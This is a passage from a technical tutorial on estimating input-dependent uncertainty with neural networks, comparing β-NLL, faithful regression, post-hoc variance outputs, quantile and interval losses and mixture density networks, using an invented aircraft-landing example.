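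*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) describes how the imbalance reinforces itself. Once the variance has adapted to the residuals, $\sigma$ is about equal to $r$ and the gradient is about $1/r$. An image with an error of 5 m then has a tenth of the influence of one with an error of 0.5 m, whereas under the squared-error loss it would have ten times the other's influence. Predictions for the easy images improve further, their variances shrink, and their share of the gradient grows again.

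A simple demonstration uses a sine wave, $0.4\sin(2\pi x)$, with added noise of standard deviation 0.01. The training set has 1,000 points over 12 periods, and the network has two hidden layers of 128 units. With the squared-error loss, the network reached the best possible fit in 100,000 updates. With the NLL, it still fitted part of the wave badly after 10 million. It first learned roughly the best straight line and a variance to match. Errors above and below the line balanced each other, so training did little to bend the line. Then a few periods began to fit and their variances fell. This reduced the effective chance of drawing each point in the remaining periods from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. In further runs with other optimisers, the typical error never fell below 0.1, ten times the noise.

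In a second test, the network had to predict the movement of an object that a simulated agent pushes along a line. The root mean squared error was 0.0192 with the NLL and 0.0068 with the squared-error loss. The NLL network assigned high uncertainty to a fraction of the data and fitted it poorly. Seitzer and colleagues examined these cases and found the physical interactions that were most important to model correctly.

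In the landing system, the neglected images might be clear photographs of sloping runways, which are rare in the training set. The network would give them a large $\sigma$, and the designers might buy a better sensor when further training would solve the problem. The average error is a poor warning sign because it can level off while the network is still changing. Seitzer and colleagues recommend plotting a histogram of the errors on a logarithmic scale, where the neglected cases appear as a long tail or a separate hump.

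### β-NLL

The repair that Seitzer and colleagues propose multiplies each example's loss by a power of its own predicted variance:

$$L_\beta=\big\lfloor\sigma^{2\beta}\big\rfloor\left(\tfrac12\log\sigma^2+\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The brackets $\lfloor\,\rfloor$ mean that the program treats the factor as a fixed number when it computes gradients. The gradient for the mean becomes $(\mu-y)/\sigma^{2-2\beta}$. With $\beta$ = 0 this is the ordinary NLL, and with $\beta$ = 1 the mean learns exactly as under the squared-error loss. For one image with $\sigma$ = 0.5 m and another with $\sigma$ = 5 m, the choice of $\beta$ has this effect:

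| β | Influence of the first image relative to the second, for equal residuals |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 1 |

The factor changes only the size of the steps, so the best variance for a given set of residuals stays the same. This holds only if the programmer treats the factor as a constant when computing the gradient. Otherwise, with $\beta$ = 1, the loss would be $\tfrac12\sigma^2\log\sigma^2+\tfrac12r^2$, which is smallest at $\sigma^2 = 1/e$, or 0.37 m², whatever the residual. The network would then output a standard deviation of 0.61 m in both clear air and fog.

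Seitzer and colleagues suggest starting with $\beta$ = 0.5. In the object-pushing test, this reduced the error from 0.0192 to 0.0064, slightly below the error with the squared-error loss. On 7 of 12 standard data sets, its predictions were statistically as accurate as the best method's. The plain NLL achieved this on 5 data sets and the squared-error loss on all 12.

The β-NLL loss does not always improve the variance estimate. On depth estimation from photographs, $\beta$ = 0.5 reduced the error from 0.3854 to 0.3789, but the average log-likelihood, where higher is better, fell from −4.52 to −7.50. Seitzer and colleagues say the right weighting depends on the task, because only the designer can decide how much a hard or noisy case matters. The β-NLL value also does not measure model quality, so an engineer has to monitor the plain NLL and the prediction error during training.

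### The faithful method and the natural parameterisation

Stirn and colleagues proposed a stricter repair in 2023, which they call faithful regression. According to *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, the method multiplies the mean's gradient by $\sigma^2$, which cancels the division by $\sigma^2$, and stops the variance loss from changing the network's shared layers. The mean then learns exactly as it would in ordinary regression, and the method needs no tuning. β-NLL with $\beta$ = 1 gives the mean the same gradient but still lets the variance loss change the shared layers.

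The drawback of faithful regression is that the variance output must use features learned only for the mean. In the tests described below, the method scored worse than a single constant variance on 7 of 13 targets, even after rescaling. On some QM9 targets, the molecules with the smallest predicted variances had larger errors than the others.

The natural parameterisation changes what the network outputs. Instead of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ it returns

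$$\eta_1=\frac{\mu}{\sigma^2},\qquad \eta_2=-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2},$$

from which a program recovers $\sigma^2=-1/(2\eta_2)$ and $\mu=\eta_1\sigma^2$. The loss is still the NLL, but its derivative with respect to $\eta_1$ is $\mu-y$, with no division by the variance. The loss is also convex in these two outputs, so it has no separate valleys in which they could get stuck, although this does not extend to the weights of a deep network. A drawback is that the position now depends on both outputs, so an error in $\eta_2$ also shifts the predicted position. On $U_0$ this version scored −2.98 after rescaling, against −2.93 for the plain NLL, and on California Housing it did slightly worse than the plain NLL.

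### Features that omit the noise

If the features learned for predicting the mean no longer encode how hazy the image is by the last layer, a variance output on that layer predicts nearly the same spread for every image, even when the predicted positions are accurate.

The features may also still contain the information, but in a form that a simple output cannot use. A linear variance output takes one weighted sum of the features and converts it into a positive number, so the variance can only rise or fall along one direction. It cannot represent noise that is low in the middle of the feature space and grows on all sides.

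*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* tests which explanation is right by giving the last layer a more flexible variance output, a small network with one hidden layer. With well-chosen regularisation, this output matched the best linear one from an earlier layer on 10 of 13 targets and came closer on $U_0$, so the last layer had kept most of the information on those targets. The results suggested a real loss only for one molecular energy and for the ages in UTKFace. However, the flexible output failed badly when the regularisation was wrong.

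### Adding variance outputs to a finished network

The method that *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* proposes addresses all three faults. An engineer first trains an ordinary network with the squared-error loss and freezes it. Each held-out example then passes through the network once, and the program stores the features $z^l$ from several layers $l$. For each layer it fits a linear variance output by minimising the NLL on the held-out data:

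$$\sigma_l^2(x)=\operatorname{softplus}\big(W_l^{\top}z^l(x)\big).$$

The final prediction is an equal mixture of the resulting Gaussians, which all have the same mean. The held-out residuals have not shrunk to zero, fitting the variance cannot make the frozen mean worse, and the earlier layers may contain information that the last layer lacks. Nix and Weigend fitted the variance on held-out data with a frozen mean in 1994, but they used a small network and then added a phase of joint training.

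The tests covered ten QM9 properties, UTKFace and the two tables, 13 targets in all. The QM9 network learned from 110,000 molecules, with 10,000 held out and 10,381 for testing. The age network was a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with 2,410 held-out photographs. Every competing method had its variances rescaled on the same held-out data, and β-NLL also had its $\beta$ chosen there. The table shows the test NLL for six targets:

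| Target | Constant variance | Plain NLL | Natural | β-NLL | Faithful | Added outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QM9, $U_0$ | −2.85 | −2.93 | −2.98 | −2.86 | −2.32 | **−3.46** |
| QM9, orbital energy | −1.69 | −1.94 | −1.91 | −1.92 | −1.72 | **−1.96** |
| QM9, polarisability | −0.41 | −1.36 | −1.29 | **−1.40** | −0.67 | −1.04 |
| UTKFace, age | 3.43 | 3.37 | 3.41 | 3.32 | 3.60 | **3.25** |
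| California Housing | 0.663 | 0.546 | 0.596 | **0.434** | 0.494 | 0.519 |
| Year | 3.60 | 3.38 | 3.38 | **3.35** | 3.38 | 3.36 |

The added outputs had the best average on 10 of the 13 targets. On $U_0$, their advantage over the plain NLL was 0.53, so the observed value typically received about 1.7 times as much probability density. Many other differences were small.

β-NLL won on the remaining three. The paper names only Year as an exception in its main comparison, though it later acknowledges the loss on California Housing, where faithful regression also did better. On polarisability, the frozen network itself was the problem. Its mean error was 0.077, against 0.043 for the β-NLL network, and no variance output can repair a poor prediction.

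The NLL depended heavily on which layer the variance output used. On $U_0$, an output on the last layer alone scored −0.84, with very large differences between training runs, while the best single layer scored −3.37. One linear output on all the layers together scored −3.22. Replacing that linear output with a small network raised the NLL to 5.64 at the default regularisation, so a variance output can overfit held-out data too.

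With only 200 held-out molecules, the mixture still beat the networks trained jointly for mean and variance when predicting a related energy. Only the variance fit used so few, because the full held-out set of 10,000 had already been used to decide when to stop training the mean. Using the same molecules for both steps also makes their residuals slightly too small. For the landing system, 200 images would be very few if only 1 in 20 shows fog, because the estimate of the variance in fog, which matters most, would then rest on 10 images.

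The method is practical for models that would take too much computation to retrain. Fitting the variance outputs took about one hour on an ordinary processor, while training one network took about 16 hours on a graphics processor. On UMA, a model of atomic energies trained on 100 million molecules, the mixture lowered the NLL to −1.36, from 0.290 with a constant variance. The single output on all layers was unreliable on UMA, with an average NLL of 2.07 and a standard error of 1.93.

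A mixture of Gaussians has heavier tails than one Gaussian with the same variance, so the multiplier of 3.29 does not apply, and the designers of the landing system would have to calculate the bound from the mixture itself. The added outputs can also be worse at flagging unfamiliar inputs. In pairs of one QM9 molecule and one from another collection, the variance for $U_0$ was higher for the unfamiliar molecule 71% of the time, compared with 91% for the plain NLL network.

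Bramlage and Curio's separate variance network is an alternative when the model's inner layers are inaccessible, because it needs only the model's input and output. On indoor depth estimation, it achieved an NLL of −2.33, against −1.72 for an ensemble of five networks. They fitted it on about 3,000 images from the original training set rather than on held-out data, which is safe only if the frozen model does not fit those images much more closely than new ones. In that test, the variance network was as large as the model itself, whereas the linear outputs add almost nothing to the model's size.

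### Bad optimisation or early stopping?

Seitzer and colleagues blame the NLL's weighting for poor predictions. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* reports no such failure when training continues until the mean stops improving. On QM9, the plain NLL's mean absolute error was at most about 7% above that of the squared-error loss, and on several targets it was lower. The paper suggests that other researchers stopped training when the NLL on validation data (examples set aside for such decisions) was lowest. Variance overfitting makes that NLL rise early, while the predictions are still improving, so the chosen network would predict the mean poorly for reasons unrelated to the weighting.

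Some of the earlier results fit this suspicion. In the object-pushing test, Seitzer and colleagues chose the network by its validation likelihood, and its error was nearly three times that of a network trained with the squared-error loss. For depth estimation, they chose the network by its prediction error, and the gap was only 2%.

Early stopping cannot explain the poor fit to the sine wave, which persisted after 100 times as many updates as the squared-error loss needed. But that example is extreme. The typical residual is 0.28 where the network predicts a flat line through the wave and 0.01 where it fits the wave, so the weights differ by a factor of about 800. The network also started with no useful features, whereas the ResNet-50 had already learned from a large image collection.

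The two papers also measure accuracy differently. Seitzer and colleagues report the root mean squared error, which a few very bad predictions can dominate. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* reports the mean absolute error, which is less sensitive to them, so a small neglected group of molecules could go unnoticed in the QM9 results.

One experiment could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers would train the same network on both papers' data sets with each of three losses (squared error, plain NLL and β-NLL), continuing well past the point where the mean stops improving and saving the network at regular intervals. From each run they would select one saved network by validation NLL and another by validation prediction error, then compare the two on test data, including the error on the worst-fitted tenth. If the network trained with plain NLL catches up when selected by prediction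 error, early stopping was the cause. If its error on the worst-fitted tenth is still higher than with the squared-error loss, the weighting is the cause. Repeating the runs with and without pretrained features would show whether a network like the one for landing is at risk.

Until such results are available, the landing system's designers can guard against both causes by training a network with squared-error loss for comparison and using prediction error to decide when to stop training. The table lists what to look for.

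| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL falls on training data but rises on held-out data | Variance overfitting | Compare the average of $r^2/\sigma^2$ on both sets | Fit the variance on held-out data, or rescale it there |
| Clear images of one kind keep a large error and a large σ | Unequal weighting | Compare errors by image type with a squared-error network; plot them on a log scale | β-NLL, starting at β = 0.5 |
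| Accurate positions, but almost the same σ for all images | Features unsuited to the variance, or a collapsed variance | Fit linear variance outputs to earlier layers on held-out data | Combine outputs from several layers |
| Nearly constant positions with a large σ | Penalty on the mean too strong relative to the variance | Vary the two penalties in small steps | Search along $\rho=1-\gamma$ |
| Later versions of the network predict better than the chosen one | Stopping on validation NLL | Choose again from the same run by prediction error | Stop on prediction error, then fit or rescale the variance |
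| With β-NLL at β = 1, σ is near 0.61 in the training units for every image | Gradient passes through the weighting factor | Fix the residual at 2 and minimise over σ; the result should be 2 | Treat the factor as a constant |

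## Predicting quantiles, intervals and mixtures

A mean-variance network that predicts the variance exactly can still give a wrong bound, because the multiplier of 3.29 assumes Gaussian errors. The table shows six invented error distributions for a foggy image. All have a standard deviation of 3 m, so a Gaussian output would give each the same 95% interval of ±5.88 m and bound of 9.87 m, which is just inside the operating limit.

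| Error distribution | Share within ±5.88 m | Errors beyond 9.87 m, per 1,000 | Bound exceeded 1 time in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 95.0% | 1.0 | 9.9 m |
| Laplace | 93.7% | 9.5 | 14.7 m |
| Student-t, 4 degrees of freedom | 95.0% | 9.6 | 18.3 m |
| Exponential (long tail on one side) | 94.8% | 13.7 | 17.7 m |
| Two equal peaks 5.7 m apart | 99.9% | practically 0 | 5.9 m |
| Main peak, and a second 28 m away with 1% probability | 99.0% | 10 | 29.4 m |

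The errors in the last row could arise when only one painted line shows through the fog, and that line is probably the runway edge but might belong to a taxiway. The Student-t and exponential errors would pass a coverage test at 95%, yet they exceed the bound about 10 and 14 times too often. With two equal peaks, the bound is needlessly wide and the predicted position lies between the peaks. The aircraft is within 1 m of the predicted position in only 3% of cases, compared with 26% for Gaussian errors.

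A Gaussian interval can also be wider than necessary when errors are skewed. The exponential errors never fall below −3 m, so an interval from −3 m to 6 m has the same coverage as the Gaussian one and is a quarter narrower. In *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning*, Pearce, Zaki and colleagues (2018) compared networks using 200 training points with exponential noise. The Gaussian network's 95% intervals were significantly wider than those of networks that predicted the two ends directly.

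### Laplace and Student-t outputs

The smallest change keeps the two outputs and replaces the Gaussian in the loss with a heavier-tailed distribution. For a Laplace distribution with scale $b$, the loss is $\log b+|r|/b$, where $r$ is the residual. The $b$ that minimizes the loss is the mean absolute residual, and the predicted position becomes the median instead of the mean. The four residuals used earlier, −5, 1, 1 and 3 m, give $b$ = 2.5 m. The bound for a miss rate $p$ is $b\ln(1/p)$, or 17.3 m at 1 in 1,000, compared with 9.87 m for the Gaussian.

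The Student-t distribution has a scale $s$ and a number of degrees of freedom $\nu$, and smaller values of $\nu$ mean heavier tails. With $\nu$ fixed, the loss is

$$\log s+\frac{\nu+1}{2}\log\!\left(1+\frac{r^2}{\nu s^2}\right).$$

The Student-t loss grows slowly for large residuals, so one wrong label affects training less than it would with the Gaussian loss. A residual ten times the scale adds 50 to the Gaussian loss but only 8.1 to the Student-t loss at $\nu$ = 4. If the network also predicts $\nu$, the loss must include the terms in $\nu$ that this formula omits.

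At $\nu$ = 4, the bound for a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 is 8.61 times the scale, or 6.09 standard deviations. For a miss rate of 1 in 10 million, it is 62 standard deviations, more than five times the Laplace bound, so the choice of heavy-tailed distribution also matters.

### Quantiles and the pinball loss

Quantile regression drops the assumption about shape. The 95% quantile is the value that the true position stays below with probability 0.95, and the network outputs an estimate $q$ of it directly. For a quantile level $\tau$ and a true value $y$, the pinball loss is

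$$\rho_\tau(y-q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q.\end{cases}$$

At the 95% level, an estimate that falls 2 m short of the true value costs 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, and one that overshoots by 2 m costs 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. The unequal costs push the estimate upwards until few true values remain above it. Let $F(q)$ be the probability that the true value lies below $q$. Raising $q$ slightly adds $(1-\tau)$ per metre for the values below it and saves $\tau$ per metre for those above, so the derivative of the expected loss is

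$$(1-\tau)F(q)-\tau\,(1-F(q))=F(q)-\tau .$$

It is zero where $F(q)=\tau$, which is the definition of the quantile. The argument holds for errors of any shape.

For a two-sided miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the landing network needs to output the 0.05% and 99.95% quantiles. These can lie at different distances from the predicted position, and the bound is the larger distance. *Adaptive, Distribution-Free Prediction Intervals for Deep Networks* (Kivaranovic, Johnson and Leeb, 2019) describes a network that outputs a prediction and the two ends of an interval, trained with a loss based on the pinball loss.

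Quantile outputs can overfit just as variances can. The pinball loss is zero when $q$ equals $y$, so a network that fits each training position exactly can place all its quantiles at that position.

### Crossing quantiles

Suppose the landing network predicts a 99% quantile of 8.1 m and a 99.9% quantile of 7.6 m. The true position would then lie between 7.6 and 8.1 m with a probability of −0.9%, which is impossible. Quantiles can cross like this because the pinball loss is computed separately for each level and has no term that keeps the quantiles in order. In *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression*, Chang (2025) writes that when 100 quantiles are estimated separately, more than 80% of cases can contain at least one crossing.

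The simplest fix is to sort the predicted values. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon analysed this method in 2010, according to *Estimation of Non-Crossing Quantile Regression Process with Deep ReQU Neural Networks* (2022). Taken together, the sorted values are at least as close to the true quantiles as the unsorted ones. But sorting only rearranges the network's predictions. In the example, it would raise the 99.9% quantile to 8.1 m, which may still be far too low.

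Another way to reduce crossing is to add a penalty to the loss wherever a higher quantile level gets a lower predicted value. *Generative Quantile Regression with Variability Penalty* (2023) gives the usual form as $\max(0,-\partial q/\partial\tau)$. *Deep Non-Crossing Quantiles through the Partial Derivative* (2022) points out that such penalties only discourage crossing, so some quantiles may still cross.

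The network's structure can prevent quantiles from crossing. The network can output the lowest quantile and a positive step from each quantile to the next, using softplus to keep the steps positive. *An Efficient Multi Quantile Regression Network* (2024) describes Cannon's 2017 design, which instead takes the level $\tau$ as an input and constrains the network so that its output can only rise with $\tau$. For the landing system, which needs a few fixed levels, positive steps are easier to program.

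Chang fits all quantile levels together, with explicit constraints to keep them in order. In a simulation with 3,000 points and 100 levels, the quantiles estimated this way had a typical error of 3.56, against 1.12 for quantiles estimated separately and then sorted. Chang accepts the larger error to get valid distributions, but sorting also puts the quantiles in a valid order, so the simulation is evidence for sorting. The simulation used linear models, and the result may differ for neural networks.

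### Few examples at the 99.9% level

An estimate of a quantile far in the tail depends on very few training examples. If 1,000 of the landing system's training images show fog, about 50 of their true positions lie above the 95% quantile and about one lies above the 99.9% quantile. There is a 37% chance that none lies above the 99.9% quantile.

The scarcity also makes training uneven. At the 99.9% level, about nine in ten batches of 100 images contain no position above the true quantile. Those batches lower the estimate slightly, and then a single extreme image pushes it up 999 times as strongly as an ordinary image pushes it down.

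Even a perfect fit to these images would leave the miss rate uncertain. If the designers set the bound at the largest of 1,000 foggy errors, there would be a 13.5% chance that the true miss rate was above 2 in 1,000. Conformal correction on held-out data is limited by the same shortage of extreme cases. A Gaussian output avoids this limit by estimating the spread from all the errors and assuming the tail is Gaussian too.

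### Losses that trade width against coverage

Some networks output the lower and upper ends of an interval and train on its width and coverage directly. Khosravi and colleagues introduced this approach in 2011. In the form that Pearce and colleagues give, their loss is

$$\frac{W}{R}\Big(1+\exp\!\big(\lambda\max(0,\,1-\alpha-C)\big)\Big),$$

where $W$ is the average width, $R$ the range of the true values, $C$ the coverage in the batch, $1-\alpha$ the target coverage and $\lambda$ the weight on a shortfall. Because the loss multiplies the penalty by the width, intervals of zero width bring it to zero, although they cover nothing. Pearce and colleagues found that networks occasionally reached this solution in practice.

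Their own quality-driven loss adds the two parts instead:

$$W_{\text{capt}}+\lambda\,\frac{n}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\max(0,\,1-\alpha-C)^2 .$$

Here $n$ is the batch size and $W_{\text{capt}}$ is the average width of only the intervals that contain their true value, so narrowing an interval that has already missed does not reduce the loss. Coverage counts each case as 0 or 1, so it has no useful gradient. In a toy problem with one weight, training kept shrinking the interval. Pearce and colleagues solved this by replacing the count with a smooth approximation.

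The experiments compared ensembles of five networks trained with the new loss against Gaussian ensembles on ten standard data sets, with a 95% coverage target. The new loss gave intervals that were 11.6% narrower on average over the eight data sets with a reported width comparison. One small data set had a 43% reduction, and without it the average is about 7%. On six of the eight, the Gaussian intervals also had higher coverage, so rescaling them would probably have closed part of the gap. Training with the new loss was fragile and took two to ten times as many passes through the data.

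A network can also lower this loss by missing the hardest cases. In a batch of 95 clear and 5 foggy images, it could cover every clear image and miss every foggy one. Coverage would be 95%, the penalty would be zero, and the foggy intervals would not count towards the width.

Counting all the widths weakens this incentive but does not remove it. Suppose half the images are clear, with a standard deviation of 1 m, and half are foggy, with 3 m. The narrowest intervals with 95% coverage overall miss 2.1% of the clear images and 7.9% of the foggy ones. Their average width is 7.58 m, compared with 7.84 m for intervals that miss 5% of each.

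The interval score avoids this by charging for the distance of each miss. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ it is

$$(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\,l-y)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\,y-u).$$

The interval score equals $2/\alpha$ times the sum of the pinball losses at levels $\alpha/2$ and $1-\alpha/2$, so the correct quantiles for each input minimise its expected value. In fog with a standard deviation of 3 m, the correct 95% interval has an expected score of 14.0, while a zero-width interval at the mean scores 95.7. The quality-driven loss ignores how far outside the interval a value lies, and *PIVEN* (2020), which proposes a rival method, attributes that loss's wider intervals to this. The interval score does penalise distance, but at a target miss rate of 1 in 1,000 it adds 2,000 m for each metre of a miss, so a few extreme images dominate training.

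### Mixture density networks

When an image allows two answers, an interval that covers both also covers the empty space between them. A mixture density network, which Bishop proposed in 1994, outputs several Gaussians with a weight for each. With $K$ components, weights $\pi_k$, means $\mu_k$ and variances $\sigma_k^2$, its loss for one example is

$$-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal N(y;\mu_k,\sigma_k^2).$$

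A mixture with two components needs six outputs, and a softmax function makes the weights positive and sum to one. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) works with logarithms, adding each component's log weight to its log density before combining the components.

Training can go wrong in two ways. One component may shrink onto a single training point, where the likelihood grows without limit. Alternatively, one broad component may cover several peaks while the others contribute nothing, and the mixture becomes a single Gaussian again. Chen, Bayrooti and Morad (2026), in *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization*, trace the loss of separate peaks to how the training steps are scaled. The gradient for one component's mean is

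$$\frac{\rho_k(\mu_k-y)}{\sigma_k^2},$$

where $\rho_k$ is the probability, under the current mixture, that component $k$ produced the observed value. A broad component or one with a small weight therefore learns slowly. Their method multiplies this gradient by $\sigma_k^2/\pi_k$, which cancels the division by the variance, as faithful regression does for a single Gaussian, and compensates for small weights. They report convergence up to ten times faster with almost no extra computation.

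As with a single Gaussian, a minimum variance stops a component from shrinking onto one point. *Deep Learning Framework for Enhanced Neutrino Reconstruction of Single-line Events* (2025) adds 0.00001 to each $\sigma$ for numerical stability. *Estimating Spectrum-Free Information Bounds for Generative Surrogates Beyond Conditional Collapse* (2026) uses a mixture of eight components and combines a minimum variance with a temperature setting and a small penalty. The temperature, adjusted gradually over the first half of training, moderates the component weights. The penalty keeps the average squared residual, divided by the predicted variance, near its expected value.

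### Reading a bound off two peaks

No single multiplier gives the bound of a mixture. The program has to choose a position to report, $\hat y$, and search for the distance $B$ at which the weighted tail probabilities add up to the allowed miss rate:

$$\sum_k \pi_k\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat y+B-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)+\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat y-B-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)\right]=p .$$

Suppose that an image puts the aircraft at 0 m with probability 0.7 or at 12 m with probability 0.3, with a standard deviation of 1 m around each. At 1 miss in 1,000, the bound depends on the reported position:

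| Reported position | Bound |
|---|---|
| More likely peak, 0 m | 14.7 m |
| Mean, 3.6 m | 11.1 m |
| Midpoint, 6 m | 9.1 m |
| Mean, with the mixture treated as one Gaussian | 18.4 m |

Only the midpoint keeps the bound within 10 m, although the aircraft is almost certainly not there. Two separate intervals of ±3.29 m around the peaks would better describe where the aircraft is likely to be, but the operating limit applies to the distance from one reported position.

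When the network reports the main peak, raising the other peak's weight from 0.05% to 0.2% increases the bound from 3.5 m to 12 m. A few thousand images are too few to tell these weights apart, so the designers should treat a known source of confusion, such as a parallel taxiway, as a fault with its own risk allowance.

### Matching the distribution across a batch

Mohammadi-Seif, Soares and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, propose a loss for two-peaked targets that needs no mixture. Their network returns one number per input. The loss combines the root mean squared error (RMSE) with a distance $D$ between the distribution of all predictions in a batch and that of the true values:

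$$N(\text{RMSE})+\alpha\,N(D),\qquad N(z)=1-\frac{1}{1+z}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the distance term, not a miss rate. The most successful version uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves. Some versions also penalise a difference in range, but this extra penalty proved unnecessary.

The tests used 17 data sets. Two were synthetic, three were ordinary tables whose targets the researchers gradually pulled apart into two groups, and five were tables with naturally occurring peaks. In the other seven, the network predicted how badly an image classifier would do on each picture. The table gives the RMSE and then the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the predictions and true values have the same overall distribution.

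| Data | Wasserstein loss, α = 1 | Mixture network | Quantile network | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, two peaks | 3.65 / 0.37 | 3.82 / 0.54 | 2.87 / 0.55 | 2.70 / 0.72 |
| Tables, fully separated | 0.581 / 0.339 | 0.607 / 0.411 | 0.503 / 0.469 | 0.496 / 0.483 |
| Tables, two natural peaks | 0.367 / 0.291 | 0.525 / 0.300 | 0.338 / 0.301 | 0.346 / 0.327 |
| Table, three peaks | 0.153 / 0.452 | 0.069 / 0.338 | 0.101 / 0.429 | 0.131 / 0.429 |
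| Images, two peaks | 1.208 / 0.301 | 1.254 / 0.320 | 1.141 / 0.476 | 1.114 / 0.552 |

Mohammadi-Seif and colleagues conclude that their method strictly dominates mixture networks, whose larger RMSE they attribute to unstable training. The synthetic results suggest that both methods' errors may instead come simply from picking one of two equally good answers. In both data sets the two answers are symmetric around zero, so always answering zero gives an average RMSE of about 2.6, and picking one answer at random gives about 3.7. The mixture network's 3.82 and the new loss's 3.65 are both close to the figure for picking at random.

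The mixture network was also better on the three-peaked table. On the two-peaked images, every method had an RMSE above 1, which is no better than always predicting the average of the standardised targets. That comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well the methods predict individual cases.

The main drawback for the landing system is that matching the distribution across a batch gives no spread for a single image. If an image is consistent with two positions, the network returns a single number without a bound.

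### The critical-heat-flux study

Critical heat flux is the heat flow at which a boiling coolant suddenly stops cooling a surface well, a safety concern in nuclear reactors. In *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification*, Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues (2026) compared several outputs on 22,872 measurements from heated tubes. They used 80% of the data for training, 10% for choosing models and 10% for testing, and aimed for 95% coverage. Conformal prediction, which sets the interval width from held-out errors, left the original network unchanged. The other methods learned the prediction and its uncertainty together.

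| Method | Prediction error | Average distance to the bound | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, constant width | 10.1% | 31.4% | 93.1% |
| Conformal, width depends on input | 10.1% | 22.8% | 96.9% |
| Gaussian output | 10.8% | 20.8% | 97.2% |
| Bayesian Gaussian output | 11.1% | 17.5% | 95.6% |
| Quality-driven interval | 10.1% | 24.0% (19.2% below, 28.7% above) | 96.0% |

The Bayesian network, which averages over many plausible sets of weights, had the narrowest bounds and the largest prediction error. The quality-driven network was as accurate as the original, and its upper bound was farther from the prediction than its lower bound, which is impossible with a symmetric Gaussian.

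The Gaussian network's bounds were wide partly because of how its loss was weighted. Cazzola and colleagues gave the log term a weight of 0.4 and the residual term 0.6, whereas the ordinary NLL weights them equally. The variance that minimizes their loss is 1.5 times the mean squared residual, so the standard deviation is 22% too large. With equal weights and the same residuals, the average distance would have been about 17%.

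The quality-driven loss was also sensitive to the network's structure. When Cazzola and colleagues gave the prediction and the bounds separate heads, the upper bound fell below the prediction in 598 cases, 2.6% of the data. Having the network output positive distances from the prediction to each bound would have prevented this.

The study supports the conclusion that all these methods can find where the data are noisy. It does not show that learning the uncertainty during training helps a network represent the different boiling regimes, which its authors argue because the bounds widened in the transition between regimes. Bounds from the conformal method with input-dependent widths widened there too, even though the network was unchanged, and none of the jointly trained networks predicted better than the original. Every experimental source contributed to both the training and the test data,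 so the coverage figures may not hold for a new laboratory, just as a landing network's might not hold for a new airport.

### Choosing an output

| Errors on held-out data | Output | Bound for 1 miss in 1,000 | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, with nearly Gaussian tails | Mean and variance | $3.29\,\sigma$ | Bound too small if the tails are heavier |
| Symmetric, with more large errors than a Gaussian | Laplace or Student-t | $6.91\,b$, or $8.61\,s$ at $\nu$ = 4 | Tail shape is still an assumption |
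| Skewed, with many examples beyond the required level | Quantiles with positive steps between them | Larger distance to the 0.05% and 99.95% quantiles | Too few extreme examples |
| Skewed, and only one interval needed | Two ends, trained with the interval score | Larger distance to either end | A few extreme misses dominate training |
| Any shape, where only average coverage and width matter | Two ends, trained with the quality-driven loss | Larger distance to either end | Misses concentrate on the noisiest inputs |
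| Two or more separate answers | Mixture density network | Numerical search over the mixture | Lost peaks and unreliable small weights |

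## Noise estimates for classes, bounding boxes and human preferences

The outputs described so far predict a number. Other networks classify objects, draw bounding boxes around them, or score texts by how much people will like them. These networks can also estimate noise, but their outputs are different, and so is the meaning of a bound.

### Softmax probabilities as a noise estimate

Suppose a second network in the invented landing system decides whether an image shows a runway, a taxiway or a road. It computes a score $z_c$, called a logit, for each class $c$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

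$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

Training minimises $-\log p_c$ for the labelled class, which is the NLL for classes.

A classifier's output is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the images it gives a runway probability of 0.7 show a runway. The output then already measures how noisy the label is for such images, so the network needs no separate variance output. Kendall and Gal remark that technically every classification task has input-dependent uncertainty. But calibration is a weak requirement. If 70% of all images show a runway, a network that always outputs 0.7 is calibrated but useless. The remaining 0.3 also reflects both label noise and whatever the network has failed to learn, as a variance output does.

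The entropy, $H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$, measures how unpredictable the label is. It is 0 when one class has probability 1, 0.61 for probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and 1.10 for three equally likely classes. It does not identify the competing classes, and it can rise for reasons other than noise. Kendall and Gal trained a network to label every pixel of street scenes. The average entropy of its predictions was 0.111 on new street scenes and 0.264 on indoor photographs, which were unlike its training data. They conclude that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on data unlike the training data, which is consistent with their depth results but not with these entropies.

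### Gaussian noise on the logits

*Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification* (Collier, Mustafa and colleagues, 2021) treats the label as the class with the highest score after random noise is added to each score. If the noise is independent for each class and follows a standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve of fixed width), the resulting probabilities are exactly those of the softmax. An ordinary softmax classifier therefore assumes equal, independent noise on every class in every image. But fog may make a runway hard to tell from a taxiway while leaving it easy to tell from a road.

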